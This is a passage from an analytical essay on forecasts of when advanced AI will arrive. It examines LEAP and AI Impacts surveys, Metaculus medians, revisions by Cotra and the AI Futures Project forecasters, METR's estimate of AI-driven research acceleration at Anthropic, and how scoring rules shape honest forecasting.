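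The large moves alone are weak evidence of a trend, since 69 coin tosses would split 40 to 29 or more unevenly almost a quarter of the time. The average is better evidence because it uses everyone's answer. If individual changes roughly follow a bell curve, the shares above imply a standard deviation of about 0.9 levels. LEAP began with 60 superforecasters, so at least 204 of the 264 were experts. The standard error of the experts' average change is therefore about 0.06. The rise of 0.20 is about three times that, too large to be chance variation in individual answers.

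Many of the individual moves probably had little to do with news about AI. If a forecaster updates correctly, the squared revisions of her expected level should add up, on average, to the variance she started with. In spring 2026 the average expert gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. If the remaining 30% was split into 20% for level 7 and 10% for level 6, the expected level was 8.06 and the variance about 1.3. If half of that variance was disagreement between people, a typical member's own variance was about 0.65. Since 26% of members moved by more than one level, the average squared revision was at least 0.26, which is 40% of the typical member's variance in nine months, with more than thirteen years left before 2040. Either an unusually large share of the news came in those months, or many members were partly forming new judgments rather than updating their earlier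 ones.

The change looks larger when measured by the level each respondent considered most likely. The share of matched experts who gave their highest probability to "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%, and the most common choice among superforecasters moved from "decade" to "century". But these shares can jump even when beliefs have barely changed. Someone who gave 36% to level 7 and 35% to level 8 would change her top choice by moving just one point of probability.

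The average can also understate a change in views about extreme outcomes. Moving ten percentage points of probability from level 8 to level 10 raises the expected level by only 0.2, as much as the experts' expected level rose. But counting everyone who answered each time, the experts' probability for the two highest levels rose only from 32% to 35%, and their probability for level 8 or above rose from 63% to 70%.

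A single revision like this can't show whether the panel is underreacting.

### A demanding definition of AGI

In the same round, LEAP asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no agreed meaning. The institute defined it as a commercially available AI system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of each occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks and cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour.

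The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's members will agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Someone who holds all the median expert's views would therefore put the probability of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. She reaches 50% when the conditional probability is 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, or about 2057, so a newspaper could truthfully report either 2050 or 2057 as her median.

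The dates also depend on how quickly the panel would recognise AGI. A member who expects it in 2040, but thinks her colleagues would take five years to agree, should answer 2045. The institute's footnote describes the milestone differently again, as AI outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Top performance is a higher standard than the 90th percentile, but covering only most tasks allows more exceptions than a test applied to every occupation.

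The institute compared answers over time only for the question about AI's importance, so the 2050 date doesn't show whether the panel's timeline had moved earlier or later.

### Votes reported as probabilities

LEAP's first report contained a mistake that shows how much the wording of a question can matter. It initially stated that the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and compresses years of research into days or weeks. LEAP had actually asked members to predict what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each of three scenarios as the best match for what had happened.

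A reader noticed the difference, and another worked out why it matters. Suppose a member thinks there is a 25% chance of rapid progress. She expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it mistakenly if it doesn't. The average vote she expects is

0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 20% = 35%.

LEAP scores this question by squared error, so her best answer is 35% even though she gives rapid progress a 25% chance. Under absolute error, her best answer would be the median vote, 20%. A member with the same expectations about the panel who answered 23% would give rapid progress only a 5% chance.

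Few respondents probably did this calculation in the middle of a long survey. The question ran to more than three pages, most of them describing the scenarios. One superforecaster on the panel later said he had answered as if LEAP had asked for his probability. The 23% may therefore be an average of answers to different questions.

The institute accepted the criticism and changed the report and its online summary to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". The new description is accurate, but it can't show how each respondent interpreted the question.

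The researchers also defended the design, arguing that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true and that a panel vote would give the institute a result it can score. They said that a panel's judgement deserves more trust than any one member's, and that their main findings had other support. The critics agreed that the problem concerned only one of 18 questions. They suggested asking members first for their own probability and then, separately, for the panel's likely verdict, which would keep a scoreable question without hiding what people believe.

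The reader who noticed the error also objected to the choice of scenarios. Even the "slow" one included robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Someone who expected less had no suitable answer and could only predict votes for "slow". If LEAP repeats the question with a fourth scenario or asks directly for probabilities, the answers could change a great deal even if the members' expectations stay the same.

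### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has the longest survey series. It asks researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, defined as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assume that science continues without major disruption. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, gives the year by which the forecast probability reached 50% in each edition.

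| Survey | Conferences and journals sampled | 50% chance by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 2061 | 45 |
| Summer 2022 | 2 | 2059 | 37 |
| October 2023 | 6 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 6 | 2042 | 18 |

The expected wait has fallen by 27 years. Eight of those years passed between the surveys, and the other 19 come from the forecast date moving earlier, including 12 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts published the latest survey in September 2026, 21 months after collecting the answers, so the 2042 date doesn't reflect anything researchers learned in 2025 or 2026.

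The sample also changed most between 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) covered recent authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports on the 2023 edition, which had 2,778 respondents from six venues, almost four times as many respondents as before. Some of the revision could come from the new respondents. AI Impacts again drew on six venues in 2024, which makes the next comparison cleaner, and the date still moved five years earlier.

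In 2024, AI Impacts sent 19,874 survey invitations and received 2,052 responses, about a tenth. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. A low response rate distorts the results mainly if those who reply hold different views from those who don't. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field. The 2023 survey team found similar response rates in most groups, but the people who replied could still hold different views from others in their group who didn't.

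The survey team also thinks it reaches too few researchers at the leading AI companies, which publish less at these venues than they used to. If company researchers expect faster progress than academics, their shrinking share of the sample would have made the forecast dates later and hidden some of the upward revision. LEAP gives little support for that assumption. Its first three rounds found no systematic difference between the forecasts of industry members and other experts, although only 20 of its 76 industry members worked for the five leading companies it listed.

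### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts asked other respondents when all human occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do each of them better and more cheaply than people. Respondents gave this a 50% chance by 2164 in the 2022 survey, by 2116 in the 2023 survey and by 2098 in the 2024 survey.

These dates conflict with the ones for tasks. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The date for occupations should be the same or earlier, but in the latest survey it was 56 years later. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent had to face the contradiction. With samples this large, chance differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the gap. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why it is so large, though they think differences in definition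 and wording may contribute. Perhaps "every occupation" makes people imagine particular jobs, such as surgeon, while "every task" remains abstract.

The choice between these two questions therefore shifts the forecast date about three times as much as all the revisions to the task forecast since 2016. This is a reason to doubt that either date reflects what researchers believe. It casts less doubt on the revisions, since each question kept nearly the same wording and both forecasts moved earlier in both of the latest surveys. The gap between the two dates also shrank, from over a century in 2022 to 56 years.

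Even the answers to one question need a lot of processing. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), half of the respondents were given fixed years and asked for a probability for each, while the other half were given fixed probabilities and asked for a year for each. The analysts then turned each person's answers into a curve and combined 1,714 of these curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement.

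The method used to combine answers can change a survey's forecast. In a hypothetical survey, three researchers give machine intelligence by 2045 probabilities of 90%, 40% and 35%. The average is 55%, so the group's 50% date is before 2045. The median, or middle answer, is 40%, which would put the date after 2045. If a team changes its method between surveys, the date can move even when the answers are identical. Some accounts give the 2022 result as 2059 and others as 2060, although both dates come from the same set of answers.

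A 2019 follow-up survey by Zhang and colleagues is hard to compare with the rest of the series because it reworded many questions and changed the definition of high-level machine intelligence. AI Impacts warns against direct comparisons with much of its data.

Respondents' preference for round numbers can also make the median jump. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In 2024 the median was 10%. People tend to answer such questions with 5% or 10% rather than 7%, so the median can double when a small share of respondents switch from 5% to 10%.

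LEAP's answers are also hard to compare with those of AI Impacts. High-level machine intelligence includes physical work and must be cheaper than human workers, while LEAP's AGI needs to handle only non-physical tasks and may cost five times as much. On these points LEAP set the easier target, and its experts answered more than a year later, after further progress. Yet their median date was 2050, eight years later than the 2042 given by the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. LEAP's requirement to beat a 90th-percentile professional may explain part of the gap, and so may its broader membership, which includes economists and policy specialists. Treating the two dates as a series would wrongly suggest that experts had become more cautious.

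### A moving date on Metaculus

In *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, Anthony (2020) asked Metaculus users when the first AI system to meet a list of conditions would be devised. A companion question about the first "general" system has harder conditions. The table gives the median forecast for each question.

| Date of forecast | First weakly general AI | First general AI |
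|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | October 2027 | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The group of people forecasting on Metaculus changes over time. Its question about weakly general AI had 1,523 forecasters in February 2025 and about 1,800 by October 2026, so some of the movement in the forecast may come from people who joined in between.

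At the end of August 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI was April 2027. By July 2026 it was August 2028, sixteen months later. This shift doesn't necessarily mean that forecasters lost confidence in fast progress, because a median date moves later whenever the event fails to arrive. We can estimate this effect from the August 2025 forecast, which gave a 25% chance by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030. Linear interpolation between these points gives about a 36% chance of arrival before late July 2026.

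No system had met the conditions by then. A forecaster who learned only this would discard the 36% probability assigned to dates that had passed and take the median of the rest, which is the 68th percentile of the old distribution, or about the middle of 2029. That alone should have moved the median more than two years later. It moved sixteen months, so other news may have made the crowd expect faster progress even though its median date became later. Alternatively, many forecasters may not have returned to update their answers.

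In the three months to October 2026, the Metaculus date for weakly general AI moved almost a year earlier, and the date for general AI moved almost two years earlier. Time passing without the event only moves a median later, so new evidence, new forecasters or a new reading of the conditions must have outweighed that effect.

Another Metaculus question avoids the problem of waiting because forecasters estimate the number of months between the arrival of weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI. The median fell from 42 months in February 2025 to 33 in October 2025 and 28 in October 2026. Far fewer people answer this question, and the middle half of the distribution still runs from about eight months to nearly ten years. Even so, the steady fall suggests that forecasters were coming to expect faster progress while the main date moved later.

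### What counts as an answer

Forecasters on Metaculus have to predict when a question's specific conditions will be met, not just how the technology will progress. The question on weakly general AI requires one unified system to pass every test, including playing the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A company might have a model that could learn the game but see no reason to try. Forecasters who become convinced that nobody will bother should give a later date, even if they think AI is progressing faster than before.

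A trader cited these requirements as his reason for betting against an early date in *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a market on the prediction site Manifold. When the market opened, the Metaculus median was 18 October 2025. The Manifold market instead depended on industry experts agreeing that weak AGI had arrived, so the same AI system could count as weak AGI on one site but not on the other. Another user refused to bet on those terms because he considered such experts biased.

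A question's title also affects the answers, because some people respond without studying the conditions. Metaculus used to call its question *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, and later added the word "weakly". A user who relied on the old title would probably have imagined a more capable system, and given a later date, than one who relied on the new title.

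In October 2026 the crowd's 25th percentile for weakly general AI was 23 September 2026, a date that had already passed. Some forecasters may not have updated their predictions, and others may have thought that an existing system already met the conditions or would be found to meet them once tested. If the second group is right, the forecast date could move to the present as soon as someone runs the tests, even if AI gains no new abilities.

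## Forecasters who published their own revisions

Revisions by forecasters who publish under their own names are easier to follow than changes in a crowd's median date, because the same person made both forecasts and usually explains the change. When a crowd's median moves, readers often can't tell who changed their mind, or whether anyone did. But a named forecaster may also have changed the milestone, or the model that produces the date, as well as responding to news.

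Ajeya Cotra, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence and now works at METR, has one of the most detailed public records of forecast revisions. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project have another. Lifland also took part in Hypermind's 2021 contest. All three revised towards faster progress more than once in 2026. METR's measurements prompted many of those revisions, so the two records partly reflect the same evidence.

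### Cotra's first revision and her errors for 2025

In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Cotra estimated when someone could afford enough computing power to train an AI system with effects as large as the Industrial Revolution's. She based the requirement on biological comparisons, such as the computation a human brain performs. Her median was about 2050. In August 2022 she moved it to about 2040 and raised her probability of this happening by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She had seen larger models keep improving, but part of the ten-year shift came from her use of a less demanding definition of such a system. The rise to 35% was not unusual, since someone who updates correctly from 15% has up to a 43% chance of reaching 35% at some point.

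She answered the AI Digest survey about 2025 on 13 December 2024. When she reviewed her answers a year later, she found that they had been somewhat too high on almost every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, because OpenAI announced o3's high score a week after she answered. She predicted revenue of $17 billion, far below the actual $30.5 billion. The survey's median respondent also underestimated revenue but, unlike her, was too low on most of the benchmarks.

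Cotra had thought she tended to underestimate AI progress on benchmarks and overestimate AI's practical value. She had no registered predictions from earlier years to check this against, and in 2025 she made the opposite errors.

### From 24 hours to more than 100

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was about 40. The longest at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. The trend since 2019 pointed to slightly less than 20 hours by December, and she added a few hours because progress might have sped up recently.

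In February Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. Getting from the January record to 24 hours takes 2.3 doublings, and Opus 4.6 achieved 1.3 of them only two and a half months after the release of Opus 4.5. In early March, on Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra called her forecast much too conservative. Her new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

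The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra looked at the tasks themselves rather than taking the number literally. METR's collection had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Working from very precise specifications, AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which would have taken a person weeks or months.

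Her January range was probably too narrow. A bell curve fitted to her median and 80th percentile on a logarithmic scale gives about a 1% chance of a horizon above 100 hours. Seven weeks later, she thought a horizon that long was more likely than not. If she started at 1% and updated correctly, the chance of a rise that large was at most 1 in 50. But she never stated a probability for 100 hours, and hers might have been higher than the curve implies.

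The new guess was also based on the recent pace continuing. Growth from 12 hours in February to 100 in December takes about three doublings, or one every three and a half months.

Cotra revised her forecast partly because she changed her view of what the measure means. A team can't divide an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the last, but it can divide a project that would take one person a month, and projects that would take one person years are almost always divided. Cotra reasoned that if AI agents could reliably complete 80-hour tasks, teams of them might manage software projects of almost any length, and their measured horizon would then rise sharply. She expected this to work only partly, because splitting a six-month project into pieces that can be done without understanding the whole might itself take two months.

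METR's tasks were too short to test either of Cotra's forecasts, 24 hours or 100 hours. METR has since added longer tasks, but scoring the forecasts fairly depends on whether those tasks resemble the old ones.

In January, she also gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. Other forecasters, including some who usually expected faster progress than she did, told her this seemed a bit high. She reconsidered the forecast, but in March, after Opus 4.6, 10% seemed about right to her again.

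### Ten predictions scored in August

In January Cotra had also named five tasks that she was about 80% sure AI could do by the end of the year, and five that she was only about 20% sure it could do. She reported on Planned Obsolescence where they stood on 13 August.

| Field | Given about 80% | Status | Given about 20% | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
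| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a short film fit for a festival | Not done |
| Making games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent, much longer game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper for a top journal | Ambiguous |

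She concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. If so, everything she had expected by 31 December should have arrived between early September and mid-October.

A simple count gives weaker support for that figure. Cotra's probabilities implied that AI would manage about five of the ten tasks by the end of the year. At a steady pace, it would have done about three by 13 August, when 60% of the period had passed. It had clearly done two, or four on a generous reading. The Olympiad was in July, so that prediction couldn't have come true any earlier. The count doesn't measure how far ahead of the forecast AI was in mathematics, where Cotra saw the clearest lead.

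The ambiguous prediction about a mathematics paper matters most for the conclusion. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, with proofs that software could check. Several people told Cotra that the agents still couldn't explain the work well enough to write the paper themselves. She counted the prediction as fulfilled "in spirit" because she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics. That may be what she meant, but she made the judgement after seeing the result.

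Cotra also replaced the milestone behind her 10% forecast. In January, the milestone was that a leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than a quarter. By August, it was that the company would rather lose those staff than its AI agents. She expects both to arrive at about the same time, but a later forecast of the new milestone won't strictly be a revision of her forecast for the old one. She declined to raise her probabilities for such extreme milestones just because easier tasks had come early.

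### Kokotajlo and Lifland move in both directions

By his own account, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by the end of that year and 2027 by the end of 2022. Someone who is very unsure should expect to revise a forecast by a lot, so these three moves in one direction need not mean that he underreacted to evidence. The squares of the revisions (20, 20 and 3 years) add up to 809, which is what one would expect from a forecaster whose initial distribution over dates had a standard deviation of about 28 years. That is a reasonable amount of uncertainty about something half a century away. This is only a rough check, because the rule linking revisions to initial uncertainty strictly applies to mean dates, not medians.

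His median was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new model that put full coding automation about three years later than its old model had, mainly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding.

The model's main milestone is the automated coder, reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The November post instead forecast the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

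| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | New model |
| 2 April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| 16 August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods and evidence |
| 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027, previously 2028 | 2027, previously about 2030 | METR's report on Anthropic |

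In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report that between December and April they switched to a newer version of METR's measure and added three recent models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long the time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo alone lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of human work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

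A simple calculation roughly shows how much each change mattered to Kokotajlo. The best 80% horizon in April was 1.5 hours, and a working year is about 2,000 hours. Reaching three working years takes 12 doublings, which is 66 months at the old rate and 48 at the new one. Reaching one working year takes 10.4 doublings, or 42 months at the new rate. The faster doubling therefore saves 18 months, and the lower requirement saves another six. The full model lets growth accelerate, so its dates are earlier and the split between the two changes may differ.

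New evidence, in the form of three added models, accounts for only part of the faster doubling. The forecasters also cite METR's revised method and their own further analysis of older data. Lowering the requirement changed an assumption in the model but not the milestone itself. Without that change, Lifland's median still moved by about as much as Kokotajlo's.

### A different way to reach the same date

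By August the authors were less willing to rely on time horizons, because nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other methods. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The authors preferred the other, which starts from how much AI speeds up programmers. If U is the speed-up today, U − 1 is the part that AI adds, and the simplest version of the method assumes that this part doubles at a constant rate. The wait is then

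months to an automated coder = doubling time × log₂[(U at the milestone − 1) / (U today − 1)].

Kokotajlo put today's speed-up at 2, the doubling time at five months and the speed-up at the milestone at 20. That gives 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, so the milestone would arrive in May 2028.

The length of the wait depends heavily on today's speed-up, which nobody knows well. A METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. The wait is 33 months with a starting value of 1.2 and 13 months with a starting value of 4.

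The authors summarised the August update as timelines getting "slightly shorter", although Kokotajlo's median had come about eight months closer and Lifland's about six. Each author chose his own weights for combining the methods. The third author, Brendan Halstead, had a median of January 2029. The authors' ranges differed much more than their medians. Kokotajlo's 90th percentile was April 2030 and Lifland's was October 2070, so he still saw a 10% chance of a wait of more than forty years.

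They also clarified that all their dates assume companies go as fast as technically feasible. If companies hold back, a late milestone won't show that the forecasts were wrong.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The largest revisions followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

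METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast this score grew before and after October 2025. A speed-up of 2 means one year brings as much progress as two years at the earlier rate.

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
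| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's earlier published figure | 1.7 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's earlier one because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The figure across all developers is lower, which METR says may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. In the first case, some of the apparent acceleration may not be real.

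METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from using AI in research. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thought other factors had probably mattered in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of an earlier acceleration in three of four measures, and attributed it to a change in what companies build, namely reasoning models.

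Staff reported much larger effects. In informal polls, those using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated this as very weak evidence. People had answered with little effort. Even if each employee worked 12 times as fast, the company as a whole would not speed up that much, because experiments still need computing power and work may pile up at the steps AI can't yet do.

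Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR listed the kinds of evidence it couldn't describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could help others go faster and would make the risks worse.

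METR also disclosed that one member of its team had received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

The index covers well-specified tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic's models score close to the maximum on more and more of the index's benchmarks. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster. But further automation could speed up progress again. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it wasn't confident because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the project.

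### From METR's estimate to 2027

Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They called METR's report the biggest single source of the change.

They estimated that AI was now progressing 1.7 times as fast as before. This is close to the 1.72 that METR's figures give (1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9). In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November.

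They then tried several ways of turning the new estimate into a date.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher by |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's own figures on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
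| Keep only the runs of their model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement among these results is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of the methods use data from one company, Anthropic, and some share the same staff surveys. If Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps them, or if the company's index overstates recent progress, several of the dates would be too early for the same reason.

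The last method takes the August model, keeps only the simulated futures in which AI's contribution matches METR's estimate of 1.7, and looks at when the milestone arrives in them. Keeping only futures that also had a speed-up of about 1.2 in May 2026 moved the date later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower growth than in most of the futures that matched the 1.7 estimate. The method treats 1.7 as if METR had measured it exactly. If the true acceleration were 1.3, which METR said would not surprise it, and 80% of it came from AI, AI's contribution would be only about 1.24.

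If the August model was sound, METR's report alone probably can't justify so large a revision. Moving from a 4% chance to even odds requires evidence 24 times as likely if AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more as if it hadn't. The report is unlikely to be that strong, given METR's wide range and the lower figure across all developers. The forecasters also had other evidence, and they had lost confidence in the model. They listed possible reasons for its failure but reached no firm conclusion. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

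### Too late, or too much

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that he was surprised the report had surprised so many people. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Anthropic had said six weeks earlier, in a document about one of its models, that it was progressing at least 1.5 times as fast as before, and staff at the leading companies had been warning of rapid progress for some time. He wrote that he made only small revisions in November because he had already made his large ones.

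On this view, the AI Futures authors were correcting an earlier failure to update. The claim is easiest to defend for the overall pace, since Anthropic had already published a figure of 1.7 and METR raised it only to 1.9. METR's guess about AI's share of the acceleration was a more important addition, because the AI Futures calculation depends on it. METR called that guess substantially uncertain, and the best evidence for it may have been redacted.

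A pessimistic reading of the same report gives a much smaller effect. If the speed-up were a factor of 1.4, as METR found across all developers, and AI accounted for half of the gain, AI alone would give a speed-up of 1.2. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. A forecaster who read the evidence this way would have had little reason to revise.

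Mowshowitz thought that some people were now overreacting. On thezvi he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and objected to treating superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. These forecasters could have updated too late and then gone too far. Someone who has ignored several small pieces of evidence may give too much weight to the one that finally persuades them.

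Mother Jones reports that OpenAI later published richer data than METR had been able to, and found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's. OpenAI's researchers still found AI assistance very valuable. OpenAI and Anthropic may really be progressing at different rates, but a forecast that relies mostly on Anthropic's data should have allowed for that possibility.

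AI Futures subtitled its April post "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", and its forecasters did move their timelines later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. At least one of them now thinks AI will more likely than not be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, roughly Kokotajlo's median for AGI when *AI 2027* appeared.

Moving in both directions doesn't show that each revision was the right size. In December 2025 the authors moved their dates later mainly because they expected less help from AI before full coding automation. METR's report bears directly on that assumption. If METR is right, the December revision was a mistake and much of the November revision undid it. The authors may need to move their dates later again if OpenAI's figures turn out to be more typical.

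### Whose revisions readers can see

The AI Futures Project said in April that it tentatively planned to publish quarterly updates, so readers hear from it even when little has changed, as in August. Cotra wrote in March after one of her forecasts had started to look too low, and in August after a run of news about mathematics. Posts prompted by surprises will contain more revisions than posts on a fixed schedule. Forecasters have less reason to write when their expectations are being met, so readers are less likely to learn that a forecast was holding up.

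Mowshowitz's claim to have revised months earlier is harder to assess than the other forecasters' claims, because readers would need dated probabilities from before and after the revision. The same problem applies to sceptics' claims that the news fits what they always expected.

Some of the best-informed forecasts stay inside companies. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Its central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

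METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

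METR also saw Anthropic's forecasts of a future model's performance but didn't publish them, so outsiders can't check how well the company predicts its own progress, though its researchers see the results first. Cotra, whose colleagues wrote the report, said the debate urgently needed more and better concrete evidence.

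## How incentives shape published forecasts

Anthropic described its research speed-up less precisely in public than in private. Forecasters of all kinds can have reasons to publish something other than what they believe. Contest organisers try to remove those reasons by paying for accuracy, but some common ways of awarding prizes reward exaggeration or copying instead.

### When honesty pays

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 30% chance of happening but reports 10%. Her Brier score will be 0.9² = 0.81 if it happens and 0.1² = 0.01 if it doesn't. Given what she believes, she expects a score of

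0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.25.

An honest report of 30% would give her an expected score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, so the false report makes her score worse by 0.04 on average. The expected loss from misreporting is always the square of the gap between belief and report, which here is 0.2² = 0.04.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) defines a scoring rule as strictly proper if a forecaster gets a better expected score by reporting her true belief than by reporting anything else, whatever that belief is. The Brier score is strictly proper, so a forecaster who cares only about her expected score has no reason to misreport.

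Small departures from honesty reduce a forecaster's expected score very little, because the Brier score squares the error. If a contest pays $100 × (1 − Brier score), a forecaster who believes the probability is 30% loses $4 on average by reporting 10%, but only 25 cents by reporting 25%, which almost any outside motive could outweigh.

The choice of scoring rule also affects how much forecasters gain by estimating small probabilities carefully. The logarithmic rule scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, and the textbook chapter *Scoring Rules* notes that it is more sensitive at small probabilities. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes 1% but reports 0.1% expects to lose 0.00008, about a five-hundredth of what she would expect to lose by reporting 10% when she believes 30%. Under the logarithmic rule, the first loss is about an eleventh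 of the second. A contest that uses the Brier score therefore gives forecasters little reason to work out whether a sudden jump in AI ability has a 1% or 0.1% chance.

### Prizes for coming first

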